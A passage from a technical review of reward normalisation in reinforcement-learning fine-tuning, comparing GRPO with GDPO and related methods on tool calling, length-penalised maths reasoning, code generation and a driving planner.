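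| 0, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1, 1 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |

Group normalisation gives all three pairs the same advantages, because with two responses only the sign of the difference matters. Per-component normalisation gives a response that wins on both rewards twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. Mean-only advantages do too, so this example is evidence only against dividing by the standard deviation of the group's total reward. The NVIDIA researchers concede this, and add that in larger groups per-component normalisation produces many more distinct advantages than either alternative.

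The extra values appear when responses reach the same total in different ways. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0, 0 for correctness and 0, 1, 1, 0 for format, their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58 using the population standard deviation. Per-component normalisation gives them 0.73, 0.42 and 0.42, because only one response was correct while two earned the format reward, and the rarer success gets more weight.

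*GDPO* gives an incorrect example with three responses, which earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper claims that its method gives nonzero advantages here, but the two normalised terms cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to rewards that can take any value in *BalCapRLa*, an Apple paper on image captions. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay the same, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on the total of its rewards. This is as expected, because adding two rewards treats a point of one as worth a point of the other. Telling equal totals apart is an improvement only if the separate standard deviations weight the rewards better, since adding a random number to every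 reward would also produce more distinct advantages.

### The second normalisation

GDPO adds the normalised terms to get a sum $S_i$ for each response, then divides by the standard deviation of these sums over the whole batch:

$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)+\varepsilon}.$$

The batch mean is already zero because the sums in each group add up to zero. The division keeps the advantages from growing as the trainer adds rewards, since the sum of $K$ uncorrelated terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$. When the NVIDIA researchers left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

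GDPO takes its last divisor from the batch, but *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the second normalisation as happening within the group. In the two-response example, normalising within the group would shrink ±1.4142 back to ±0.7071 and remove the distinction GDPO was meant to preserve.

GDPO's batch step also enlarges advantages late in training, as the model masters the task and fewer groups have rewards that vary. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $M$ is the number whose rewards vary. If only 32 of 512 groups vary, the factor is 4. The weights of these groups relative to one another don't change, and Adam would cancel much of a slow increase, but a KL penalty would lose influence.

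### Training on tool calls

The training data had about 4,000 questions with reference tool calls. The format reward was 1 if the response contained all the required blocks in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how many tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference. A call to one tool with two parameters can earn four points: one for the tool, one for the parameter names and one for each value. A single wrong value leaves three points and lowers the correctness reward from 3 to 1.5, which is a larger drop than the 1 lost by failing the format check.

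The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt and five runs of each method. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use. The accuracy below is the plain average of its three categories:

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B correct format | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format |
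|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure, though by only 0.59 points on format with the larger model. The results are averages over five runs, which makes them more trustworthy than most in this field, but the paper doesn't report the spread of the final scores.

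The 0% implies that all five runs without the division ended with essentially no correctly formatted output, although the untrained model occasionally produced some. *GDPO* offers this as a sign that dropping the division can make training unstable. But the models in these runs still learned the correctness reward, which rose about as high as under GDPO and higher than under GRPO.

The different scales of the two rewards are a likely cause. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the format reward's influence on the ranking within a group, but it increases the relative weight of groups in which only the format differs. If four responses are equally correct and one has the right format, the standard deviation of the total reward is 0.43. If all four have the right format but two score 3 and two score −3 for correctness, the standard deviation is 3. Mean-only advantages therefore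 give the second group about seven times the weight of the first, while group normalisation gives them equal weight. There is good reason to enlarge the small format difference, because a program checks the format exactly and the difference contains no noise.

The failure may also have sustained itself. With a format rate of 4.74%, only about 18% of groups of four would contain a correctly formatted response. If early training on correctness lowered the format rate further, soon all responses within each group would receive the same format reward, leaving no format signal whatever the divisor.

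The 0% shows that training with mean-only advantages can fail to learn a small, reliable reward alongside a large one, but not that these advantages are unsuitable for multiple rewards in general. Multiplying the format reward by six might have helped, for instance, but the ablation didn't test this. Batch scaling of the summed reward would probably have had the same problem, because it doesn't change the groups' relative weights. In the Japanese translation task, dropping the division helped because the widely spread term was the one that misled the model.

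### When the terms cancel

Opposed rewards can also cancel when the trainer adds them, as accuracy and readability partly did in the translation example. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 1, 0, 0.99 on another. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Group normalisation turns the remaining gap of 0.01, which could be just a scoring error, into advantages of +0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last.

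In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) used GDPO on a model that answers questions about images, partly to avoid this kind of cancellation. They report accuracy about 2% higher on average than with GRPO.

Under GDPO, the two normalised terms in the example still cancel almost completely, leaving sums of 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 and −0.01. These stay tiny compared with the sums in other groups only because GDPO's last divisor is computed over the whole batch. Normalising a second time within the group would turn them into 0.00, 1.41, 0.00 and −1.42, amplifying the noise to full size again.

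### One failure among sixteen

Normalising each component separately can still enlarge small differences within a component, as it did with the penalties for document transcription. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, a format reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.24. After normalisation, the one failure gets −3.87 on that component and the others get 0.26 each, however few points the format is worth.

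If a format reward is 1 for every response in a group, $\varepsilon$ stabilises it by preventing a division of zero by zero, so the reward contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues expect $\varepsilon$ to stabilise terms that vary slightly as well, but if one response in sixteen fails, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ changes the advantage by less than 0.05%.

Suppose correctness is also worth 0 or 1 and half of the sixteen calls are correct, so correctness contributes +1 or −1 after normalisation. If the badly formatted response contains a correct call, its total is −2.87, while an incorrect call in the right format totals −0.74. Training would then discourage the correct call almost four times as strongly as the incorrect one. That may be reasonable if the software can't read a badly formatted call, but not if the format is only a stylistic preference.

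GDPO lets a trainer who considers format minor multiply the *normalised* format term by a small weight. With a weight of 0.1, the badly formatted correct call gets +0.61 and the well-formatted wrong call gets −0.97. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and combines the terms so that a minor reward can never lift a response that the main reward disfavours above one that the main reward favours. It then normalises within the group again, so a group with only small differences still gets full weight.

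The fixed scales of *Quark Medical Alignment* are a less dependable solution for a 0/1 reward. If the format rates in the table above applied, the standard deviation frozen before training would be 0.21 for the 1.5B model and 0.49 for the 3B model. A single failure in a group of sixteen would then receive an advantage of −4.41 for the smaller model, a larger penalty than under GDPO, and −1.90 for the larger model. The penalties would differ because the models had different format rates before training.

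The amplification does more harm when the small differences are noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four responses in which a nearly mastered reward fluctuates by ±0.05. Per-component normalisation inflates this to ±1.41, while the one response that succeeds on the other reward gets 1.73. If that response happens to be 0.05 below average on the mastered reward and another is 0.05 above, their sums are 0.32 and 0.84, so the response that failed on the other reward scores higher. The example fits scores from a learned reward model better than tool calls, because a format check has no random fluctuations and a failure late in training is still a real failure.

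### Reruns and new weights

Two groups repeated the tool-calling comparison later in 2026, with the same two model sizes and a newer version of the benchmark. In the comparison by He and colleagues, GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5B model (33.82% to 32.55%) but lower with the 3B model (35.58% to 36.27%). *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found GDPO ahead at both sizes. The absolute scores aren't comparable across the two papers, since the untrained 1.5B model gets 31.25% in one and 7.25% in the other.

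Zheng and colleagues also compared GDPO with several variants that weight the normalised terms differently. Each cell gives accuracy and correct format in per cent:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.46, 81.01 | 52.57, 88.76 |
| GDPO | 50.37, 97.11 | 53.66, 96.57 |
| DVAO | 48.64, 93.52 | 54.22, 97.04 |
| GD²PO-Hard | 50.13, 95.52 | 53.90, 97.00 |
| DARA, symmetric | 51.17, 97.55 | 54.15, 97.22 |
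| DARA, asymmetric | 50.59, 97.90 | 53.63, 96.50 |

GDPO's advantage in format comes almost entirely from multi-turn conversations, where the 1.5B model's correct-format rate was 91.40% with GDPO, compared with 43.24% with GRPO. Both methods exceeded 99% in the other two categories.

DVAO, which the translation section described, gives less weight to terms with little spread. GD²PO filters out responses whose terms pull in opposite directions. DARA, the method of Zheng and colleagues, gives *more* weight to terms that seldom vary. They call the share of groups in which a reward varies its density $\pi_k$. With the sample standard deviation, every such group contributes $G-1$ to the sum of squared advantages, so over a batch of $B$ groups the reward contributes

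$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1).$$

GDPO thus gives two rewards equal influence within a group where both vary, but not over the whole batch. If correctness varies in 40% of groups and format in 10%, correctness contributes four times as much. DARA makes up for this by multiplying the format term by $\sqrt{0.4/0.1} = 2$, and it caps this factor.

The factor is sensible early on, when few responses have the right format and each success is valuable. But a reward also rarely varies when the model has nearly mastered it, and the two situations can't be told apart by density alone. In the second, the symmetric version would make the −3.87 from the earlier example even larger in magnitude. The asymmetric version avoids this by enlarging only positive advantages.

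DARA mainly made training faster. With DARA, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By the end of training, all the methods except GRPO were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on the 3B model, although they are based on opposite assumptions about what a small reward spread means. The method from He and colleagues, which favours rewards with a large spread relative to their mean, also improved on GDPO's accuracy by only 0.20 points at 1.5B and 1.04 at 3B.

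Group size made a clearer difference. With the number of responses per step fixed at 2,048, GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently in small groups but reliably in groups of 16 and 32. If 5% of responses have the right format, the chance that a group contains both correctly and incorrectly formatted responses is 19% for a group of four and 56% for a group of sixteen. NVIDIA's tool-calling runs used groups of four, so that comparison may have tested GDPO under rather unfavourable conditions.

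Adding more rewards can bring back the competition between rewards that GDPO was meant to resolve. When Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for keeping the reasoning to sixteen words, the 1.5B model's format rate under GDPO fell from 97.11% to 94.39%. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GDPO also keeps the correlations between rewards, so two rewards that measure nearly the same thing still count almost double.

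### Captions, decoding speed and training without labels

Ye, Saveris and colleagues applied GDPO to image captioning with three rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are true and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's facts that it covers, and an AI judge's rating of its language. They report better results than with GRPO. Their full recipe raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 43.3 to 50.8 on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, but that gain includes the effect of the new rewards. The language rating seems most exposed to amplified noise, since most captions from a modern model are about equally fluent.

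In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used per-component normalisation to train a language model that writes several tokens at once, with rewards for correct answers and for speed. Training was steadier and reached a higher total reward than when they normalised the sum of the rewards. The paper also shows a risk of giving both rewards equal influence. If every response in a group is wrong, the correctness reward is the same for all of them, so only speed distinguishes them and training favours the fastest wrong answer. *LightningRL* therefore discards groups with no correct response and adds a separate term that makes correct responses more likely.

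*Two is better than one* trains on maths problems without reference answers. It rewards each response for the model's certainty and for the share of its group that agrees with its answer. When the researchers added the raw rewards, the certainty term outweighed the agreement term in the gradient roughly tenfold. Normalising the terms separately removed that imbalance but didn't make the rewards harder to exploit. Without a further penalty on a small set of tokens, accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Each result is from a single run.

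The most negative report is *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. This is weak evidence against the method, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. Its diagnosis of the plain version, that correctness no longer dominated because it was only one of five rewards, is more informative. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that act as caregivers, raises the same objection about safety. *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping correctness dominant and granting the other rewards only to correct responses.

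## Correct answers with a reward for brevity

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens to solve a maths problem, so trainers add a reward for short answers. Since a short wrong answer is of little use, the obvious choice is to give brevity a smaller weight than correctness. Under group normalisation, that weight has almost no effect in a group where every answer is correct.

### How the weight cancels

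Let $c_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 for an answer within a token limit and 0 for a longer one, and let the reward be $r_i = c_i + w\ell_i$. If all the answers in a group are correct, correctness is a *saturated component*, a reward term on which every response scores the same. Subtracting the mean removes it, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{w(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{w\sigma_\ell+\varepsilon} = \frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell+\varepsilon/w},$$

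where $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the group mean and standard deviation of the length term. This is the same scale invariance as before, applied to the one term that still varies.

Suppose four correct answers have length terms 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1 if $w = 1$, and 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 and 1 if $w = 0.01$. In both cases, the three short answers have a normalised advantage of +0.58 and the long one has −1.73. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the long answer's advantage at $w = 0.01$ is −1.69, and $w$ would have to fall to about 0.0002 for $\varepsilon$ to halve the advantage. If we only subtracted the mean, the long answer's advantage would be −0.75 at $w = 1$ and −0.0075 at $w = 0.01$.

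The same thing happens if all four answers are wrong. Each short answer then gets an advantage of +0.58, however small the reward for brevity is.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the cancellation for a continuous penalty. The penalty applies only when the model's final answer is correct, and only to the text written after the model first reaches that answer.

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the weight still matters. Take one answer of each kind:

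| Answer | $w = 1$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Correct, long | 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | −0.73 | −0.99 |
| Wrong, long | −1.41 | −1.21 | −1.01 |

When the brevity reward has a weight of 1, a long correct answer gets no more reward than a short wrong one, but at a weight of 0.01, length hardly affects the advantages.

The influence of length on the whole batch therefore depends on how many groups of each kind it contains. In the mixed group above, length accounts for $w^2/(1+w^2)$ of the squared advantages, and in an all-correct group whose lengths differ it accounts for all of them. Every group with any spread has the same total, so the shares average across the batch:

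| All-correct groups in the batch | Length's share, $w = 1$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| 40% | 70% | 44% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 81% | 80% |

As the model improves, more groups become all-correct and the brevity reward comes to dominate the update, even though its weight hasn't changed. If advantages were computed by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and 40% of groups were all-correct, length would account for 9% of the update at a weight of 0.25 and 0.02% at 0.01.

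*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with a 4,000-token limit. Late in one run, all sixteen answers to nearly 40% of the problems were correct and within the limit. If the length term only checks the limit, the answers in such a group all get the same reward, and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. If the length term falls with every extra token, answers of different lengths still get different rewards, and the push towards shorter ones continues at full strength.

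### One token limit, four weights

In *GDPO*, the NVIDIA researchers varied the weight directly. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on a set of 40,000 competition-level maths problems for 500 steps, with sixteen responses per problem and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. One of their tests was AIME 2024, a set of thirty hard competition problems, on which the original model solved 55.4% and went over the limit 85.6% of the time. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of responses over the limit:

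| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed GRPO's share of over-long answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. These differences correspond to two responses and one response out of 480 (sixteen for each of thirty problems). The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

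According to the researchers, the model learns to keep answers short whatever the weight on the length reward, because this is much easier than getting them right. On a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached a near-maximum length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

The cancellation is also consistent with the result, but the experiment did not test it. The paper doesn't report how many groups were all correct or all wrong, and such groups may not have been included in the updates. The training software dropped groups in which every answer had the same value of a metric called "seq_reward". If that metric is the total reward, as its name suggests, all-correct groups with mixed lengths stayed in, whereas a filter on correctness would have removed them.

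The GDPO column suggests that cancellation is at most a partial explanation. GDPO multiplies each term by its weight *after* normalising it, so the long answer in the all-correct example gets $-1.73w$ before the final division over the batch. The weight does not cancel there, yet cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference under GDPO either. A length goal that is easy to meet would explain both columns. Under GRPO, accuracy also rose by about a point with each cut, which suggests that the weight had some effect. Length losing influence in the mixed groups would explain the rise, but the paper reports no repeated maths runs, and changes of one point could be chance.

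With equal reward weights, GDPO kept answers within the length limit more reliably than GRPO in all fifteen combinations of three models and five tests. Its accuracy was higher in ten of them and lower in four. The largest accuracy gap was on AIME with the 1.5B model, where GDPO reached 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. In GRPO's training run for that model, the correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps.

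### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

The NVIDIA researchers then made the length reward conditional, so that a response earned it only if it was both short enough and correct. The total becomes $c_i(1 + w\ell_i)$, and a wrong answer earns nothing, whatever its length. The AIME results changed considerably:

| Length weight | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
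| 0.75 | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, accuracy was 3.1 points higher under GRPO and 4.6 points higher under GDPO than with the unconditional reward, but many more answers exceeded the length limit. GDPO now did better than the original model and produced about a seventh as many over-long answers.

With conditioning, the weight still cancels in all-correct groups. When every $c_i$ is 1, the reward is $1 + w\ell_i$, so the four correct answers from the first example again earn either 2, 2, 2 and 1 or 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 and 1, depending on the weight, and their advantages are the same as before. Conditioning does fix the problem in all-wrong groups, where the unconditional reward favours the shortest wrong answer.

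That difference may explain why GRPO responded much more steadily to the weight here. Hard problems seldom produce all-correct groups. With the unconditional reward, all-wrong groups on these problems can still push towards brevity at full strength for any $w$. With the conditional reward, most of the length pressure on hard problems must come from mixed groups, where the weight matters. Nobody has checked this by counting the groups. The explanation also doesn't account for GDPO's column, which has one large jump between 1.0 and 0.75 and almost no change after that.

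Part of GDPO's lead at a weight of 1.0 comes from the choice of weight. Averaged over the five maths tests, GDPO's accuracy was 2.1 points higher at 1.0 but 0.6 points higher at 0.25. It is fairer to compare the two methods at weights where they exceed the length limit about equally often. GRPO at 0.75 and GDPO at 0.25 both exceeded it in about 14% of responses, and GDPO's accuracy was 1.2 points higher (71.2% against 70.0%).

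Conditional rewards have a side effect in mixed groups, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls a dilution of the length baseline. Suppose a correct answer of length $L_i$ earns $1-\gamma L_i$ and a wrong one earns 0. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, with average length $\bar L$, subtracting the group mean gives a correct answer

$$\left(1-\frac nG\right) - \gamma\left(L_i - \frac nG\,\bar L\right).$$

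The wrong answers pull the baseline below the average length of the correct ones. If half the answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens counts as 1,000 tokens too long. The paper treats this as an exaggerated penalty. The excess is the same for every correct answer in the group, so it weakens the preference for correct answers over wrong ones without strengthening the preference for short correct answers over long ones. The weaker preference for correct answers is itself a drawback on hard problems. When every answer in the group is correct, $n = G$ and the dilution disappears.

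### Code that passes, runs and stays short

The coding experiment in *GDPO* used the conditional length reward from the start. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems. The main reward was the share of test cases that the program passed, and the length reward required it to pass all of them. A third reward, in some runs, paid 1 for code that compiled and ran without errors. These are plain averages over four benchmarks:

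| Training | Tests passed | Over the limit | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's code passed more tests than GRPO's at about the same length. With three, the pass rates were equal, and GDPO had fewer over-long answers and fewer errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate by 1.4 points, while GRPO's rose by a point.

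Unlike the length reward, the error reward cannot dominate the advantages when every program in a group passes all its tests, because those programs have all run without errors. It can dominate when every program fails every test, because the only difference left is whether the code crashed. The researchers did not make this reward conditional, and they ran no weight sweep to show how much it mattered.

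### Small weights that still shorten answers

Stronger hints of the cancellation come from studies that compare very different weights. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) tested an existing penalty that applies only to correct answers and depends on their length relative to the group. After 800 steps, answers on MATH500 averaged 1,349 tokens with a weight of 0.01 and 1,265 with a weight twenty times larger, compared with 5,788 under ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, where all-correct groups should be rarer, answers were roughly 10,000 tokens long with either weight.

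This is close to what the cancellation predicts for easy problems, where only length would still vary. But the weight did affect accuracy, which fell on MATH500 from 87.2% under ordinary GRPO to 76.0% with the small weight and 60.5% with the large one.

Li and colleagues blame adding a length term to the task reward, since the term contributes to the advantage even when the task reward hardly differs within the group. Their method instead multiplies the task reward by $1/(1+\alpha L_i/\bar L)$, where $\bar L$ is now the average length of the whole group. It reached 88.7% on MATH500 with 2,405 tokens. Multiplication helps when task rewards are low, because it scales the length differences down with them. It changes little when rewards are 0 or 1 and every answer in the group is correct. For correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34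 if $\alpha$ is tiny, and 1.51, 0.23, −0.59 and −1.15 if $\alpha = 1$. The method handles this case by filtering out groups in which every response earns the maximum task reward.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, went looking for the cause of collapse, in which a model's answers become too short to reason properly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of sixteen, a brevity bonus of weight 0.3 for correct answers and a length term of weight $\beta$ for wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens:

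| Step | $\beta = 0$, first run | $\beta = 0$, second run | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

They conclude that even a tiny penalty on wrong answers is enough to cause collapse, because all-wrong groups amplify it. The amplification is real, but the table is weak evidence that it caused the collapse. At steps 400 and 800, the run with $\beta = 0.01$ was almost indistinguishable from the second run with no such penalty, so both could have collapsed for the same reason. The bonus for correct answers is an obvious candidate, since its weight of 0.3 cancels in all-correct groups. The wider comparison is stronger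 evidence, since all eight configurations with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, against one of the six without.

The length term also has opposite signs in the analysis and in the reward formula printed for these runs. The analysis assumes that a wrong answer of length $L_i$ earns $-\beta L_i$. The printed formula gives it $-\beta(1-L_i/L_{\max})$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. This reward rises with length, so it would make answers longer in an all-wrong group. Either the formula has a misprint or the proposed mechanism cannot explain these runs.

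The advantages stay bounded as the lengths in a group converge, although Lee and colleagues write that they diverge to infinity. Their own proposition gives each of two responses an advantage of magnitude exactly 1, and with sixteen responses no advantage can exceed 3.87. The problem is that the pressure towards brevity does not weaken as the lengths converge. The reward pushes an all-correct group whose answers range from 600 to 620 tokens towards brevity as hard as one whose answers range from 3,000 to 6,000.

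This also explains why fixed token limits are stable. A limit is safer because the pressure to shorten answers ends once every answer is below it. They argue instead that a limit has no slope, so no feedback can form, but a policy gradient uses only the reward's values, never its slope.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, gives a bonus only for correct answers, measures length against a running average and adjusts the bonus weight when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 2,134 tokens. Normalisation cancels the bonus weight in groups where every answer is correct, so adjusting the weight can affect training only through groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse, and a few more seeds would show how much the adjustment contributes.

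### Dropping the all-correct groups

Chang and colleagues address this by switching from GRPO to DAPO, which updates only on groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Rewards in these groups always differ by correctness as well as length, so the coefficient still controls how much length counts relative to correctness.

Their experiments give little evidence on whether this is why it worked. After 250 steps of plain GRPO, a penalty coefficient of 0.0002 per token led to 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length than one of 0.0005. So the coefficient still had an effect, presumably because of the mixed groups. With the larger coefficient, DAPO made answers as short in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600, even though removing the groups where length has most influence should slow the shortening. Chang and colleagues attribute the speed to DAPO's separate penalty for over-long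 answers.

Liu and colleagues avoid the weight by cutting off every answer at 4,000 tokens and giving unfinished ones zero. The reward is still 0 or 1, so it has no small length term for the division to enlarge. Batch scaling, the first of three further changes they found useful, gave about 3 points higher accuracy on AIME than group scaling at similar length, in one run of each. Ge and colleagues, who trained on maths without a length reward, instead found group scaling as good or better. Liu and colleagues attribute their gain to noise that arises when the limit cuts correct reasoning short.

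The second change raised the clipping threshold, which let training reinforce rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" more strongly and kept the model's output from becoming too uniform. The third discarded groups whose rewards were all 0 or all 1. Without this filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues say that training on easy problems had made the model too brief, but the discarded groups have zero advantages, so they can't have shortened the answers. It is more likely that the filter helped by replacing them with harder problems, which need longer reasoning.

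When length has a separate reward, discarding all-correct groups removes the problems the model has mastered. Shorter answers should do the least harm on these problems, so a trainer may want the model to learn brevity from them in particular. If the answers become too short, some will be wrong, so the group will again contain both correct and incorrect answers and correctness will regain its weight. The collapsed runs suggest that this correction can come too late, perhaps because habits learned on easy problems carry over to hard ones. A trainer can keep the all-correct groups and control how much they count by applying the weight after normalisation, as GDPO does, or by dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

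## Driving plans in which a collision should outweigh discomfort

A driving planner has to avoid collisions, obey the speed limit, make progress and drive smoothly, but these goals are not equally important. Reward sizes can reflect these priorities by penalising a collision far more than a jerky turn. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) argues that group normalisation removes this difference when the two faults occur in different groups.

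Tang and colleagues' planner is a small transformer with about five million parameters. It represents driving as a sequence of half-second movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. They first trained it to imitate human drivers in nuPlan, a benchmark with over 1,300 hours of recorded driving. More than 10% of the training scenes contain speeding, so the planner learns some bad habits from imitation alone. They then trained it with GRPO on 100,000 scenarios, sampling four plans for each, while a frozen copy of the model predicted how other road users would respond.

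### What a collision costs

At each step $t$, a plan earns

$$R_t = S_t\,C_t.$$

The safety factor $S_t$ is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and hits nothing, and 0 otherwise. The second factor, $C_t$, combines four scores between 0 and 1: time to collision (weight 5), comfort (2), speed (2) and progress (1). The paper treats $C_t$ as between 0 and 1, so the weights are presumably divided by ten.

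On that scale, an uncomfortable step lowers the reward by 0.2 and a collision removes the whole reward, which is at most 1. Safety therefore has absolute priority within a single step but not over a whole plan, although Tang and colleagues describe the priority as absolute. Five uncomfortable steps lower a plan's reward by as much as a one-step collision.

Larger penalties make the effect of normalisation easier to see. Suppose a collision costs 10 points and slight discomfort costs 0.1:

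| Group | Rewards | Mean-only advantages | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision | 0, 0, 0, −10 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −7.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| One uncomfortable plan | 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.075 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| One of each | 0, 0, −0.1, −10 | 2.525, 2.525, 2.425, −7.475 | 0.585, 0.585, 0.562, −1.732 |

Normalisation removes the hundredfold difference between the penalties for a collision and for discomfort in the first two groups. The difference remains in the third, where the colliding plan's advantage is 2.317 below that of a faultless plan and the uncomfortable plan's is only 0.023 below. The planner can still learn that a collision is worse than discomfort from scenarios in which it risks both. But a scenario that risks only a slightly rough ride produces as strong an update as one that risks a collision.

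### The weight of unsafe groups

Tang and colleagues start from the factor $1/\sigma$ on each group's gradient and show why $\sigma$ tends to be larger in groups with a safety violation. If a violation sets a fraction $\alpha$ of the rewards to zero, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[C]^2.$$

This exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.3 and the average of $C$ is above 0.8, as it was for their pretrained planner. For example, if $C$ has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, and violations zero 10% of the rewards, the group's standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.286. (The proof compares an unsafe group with the same group without its violations. A safe group in which plans differ in time to collision can have a spread just as large.)

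They conclude that GRPO gives unsafe groups less weight. That is true per point of reward, but after normalisation each group has the same total weight, whether it is safe or unsafe. Unsafe groups lose influence because they are rare. After pretraining, nearly 80% of groups contained no violation. With the standard deviations in the example, if 20% of groups were unsafe, they would supply 67% of the batch's squared deviations from the group means before dividing by the standard deviation, and 20% after. If only 5% were unsafe, the division would reduce their share from 30% to 5%.

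The planner computes each decision's advantage by summing the normalised rewards from that step onwards, which adds a further distortion. Tang and colleagues score progress and speed for the entire plan and assign those scores to every step, so a small difference in progress counts at each one, but a brief collision counts only while it lasts.

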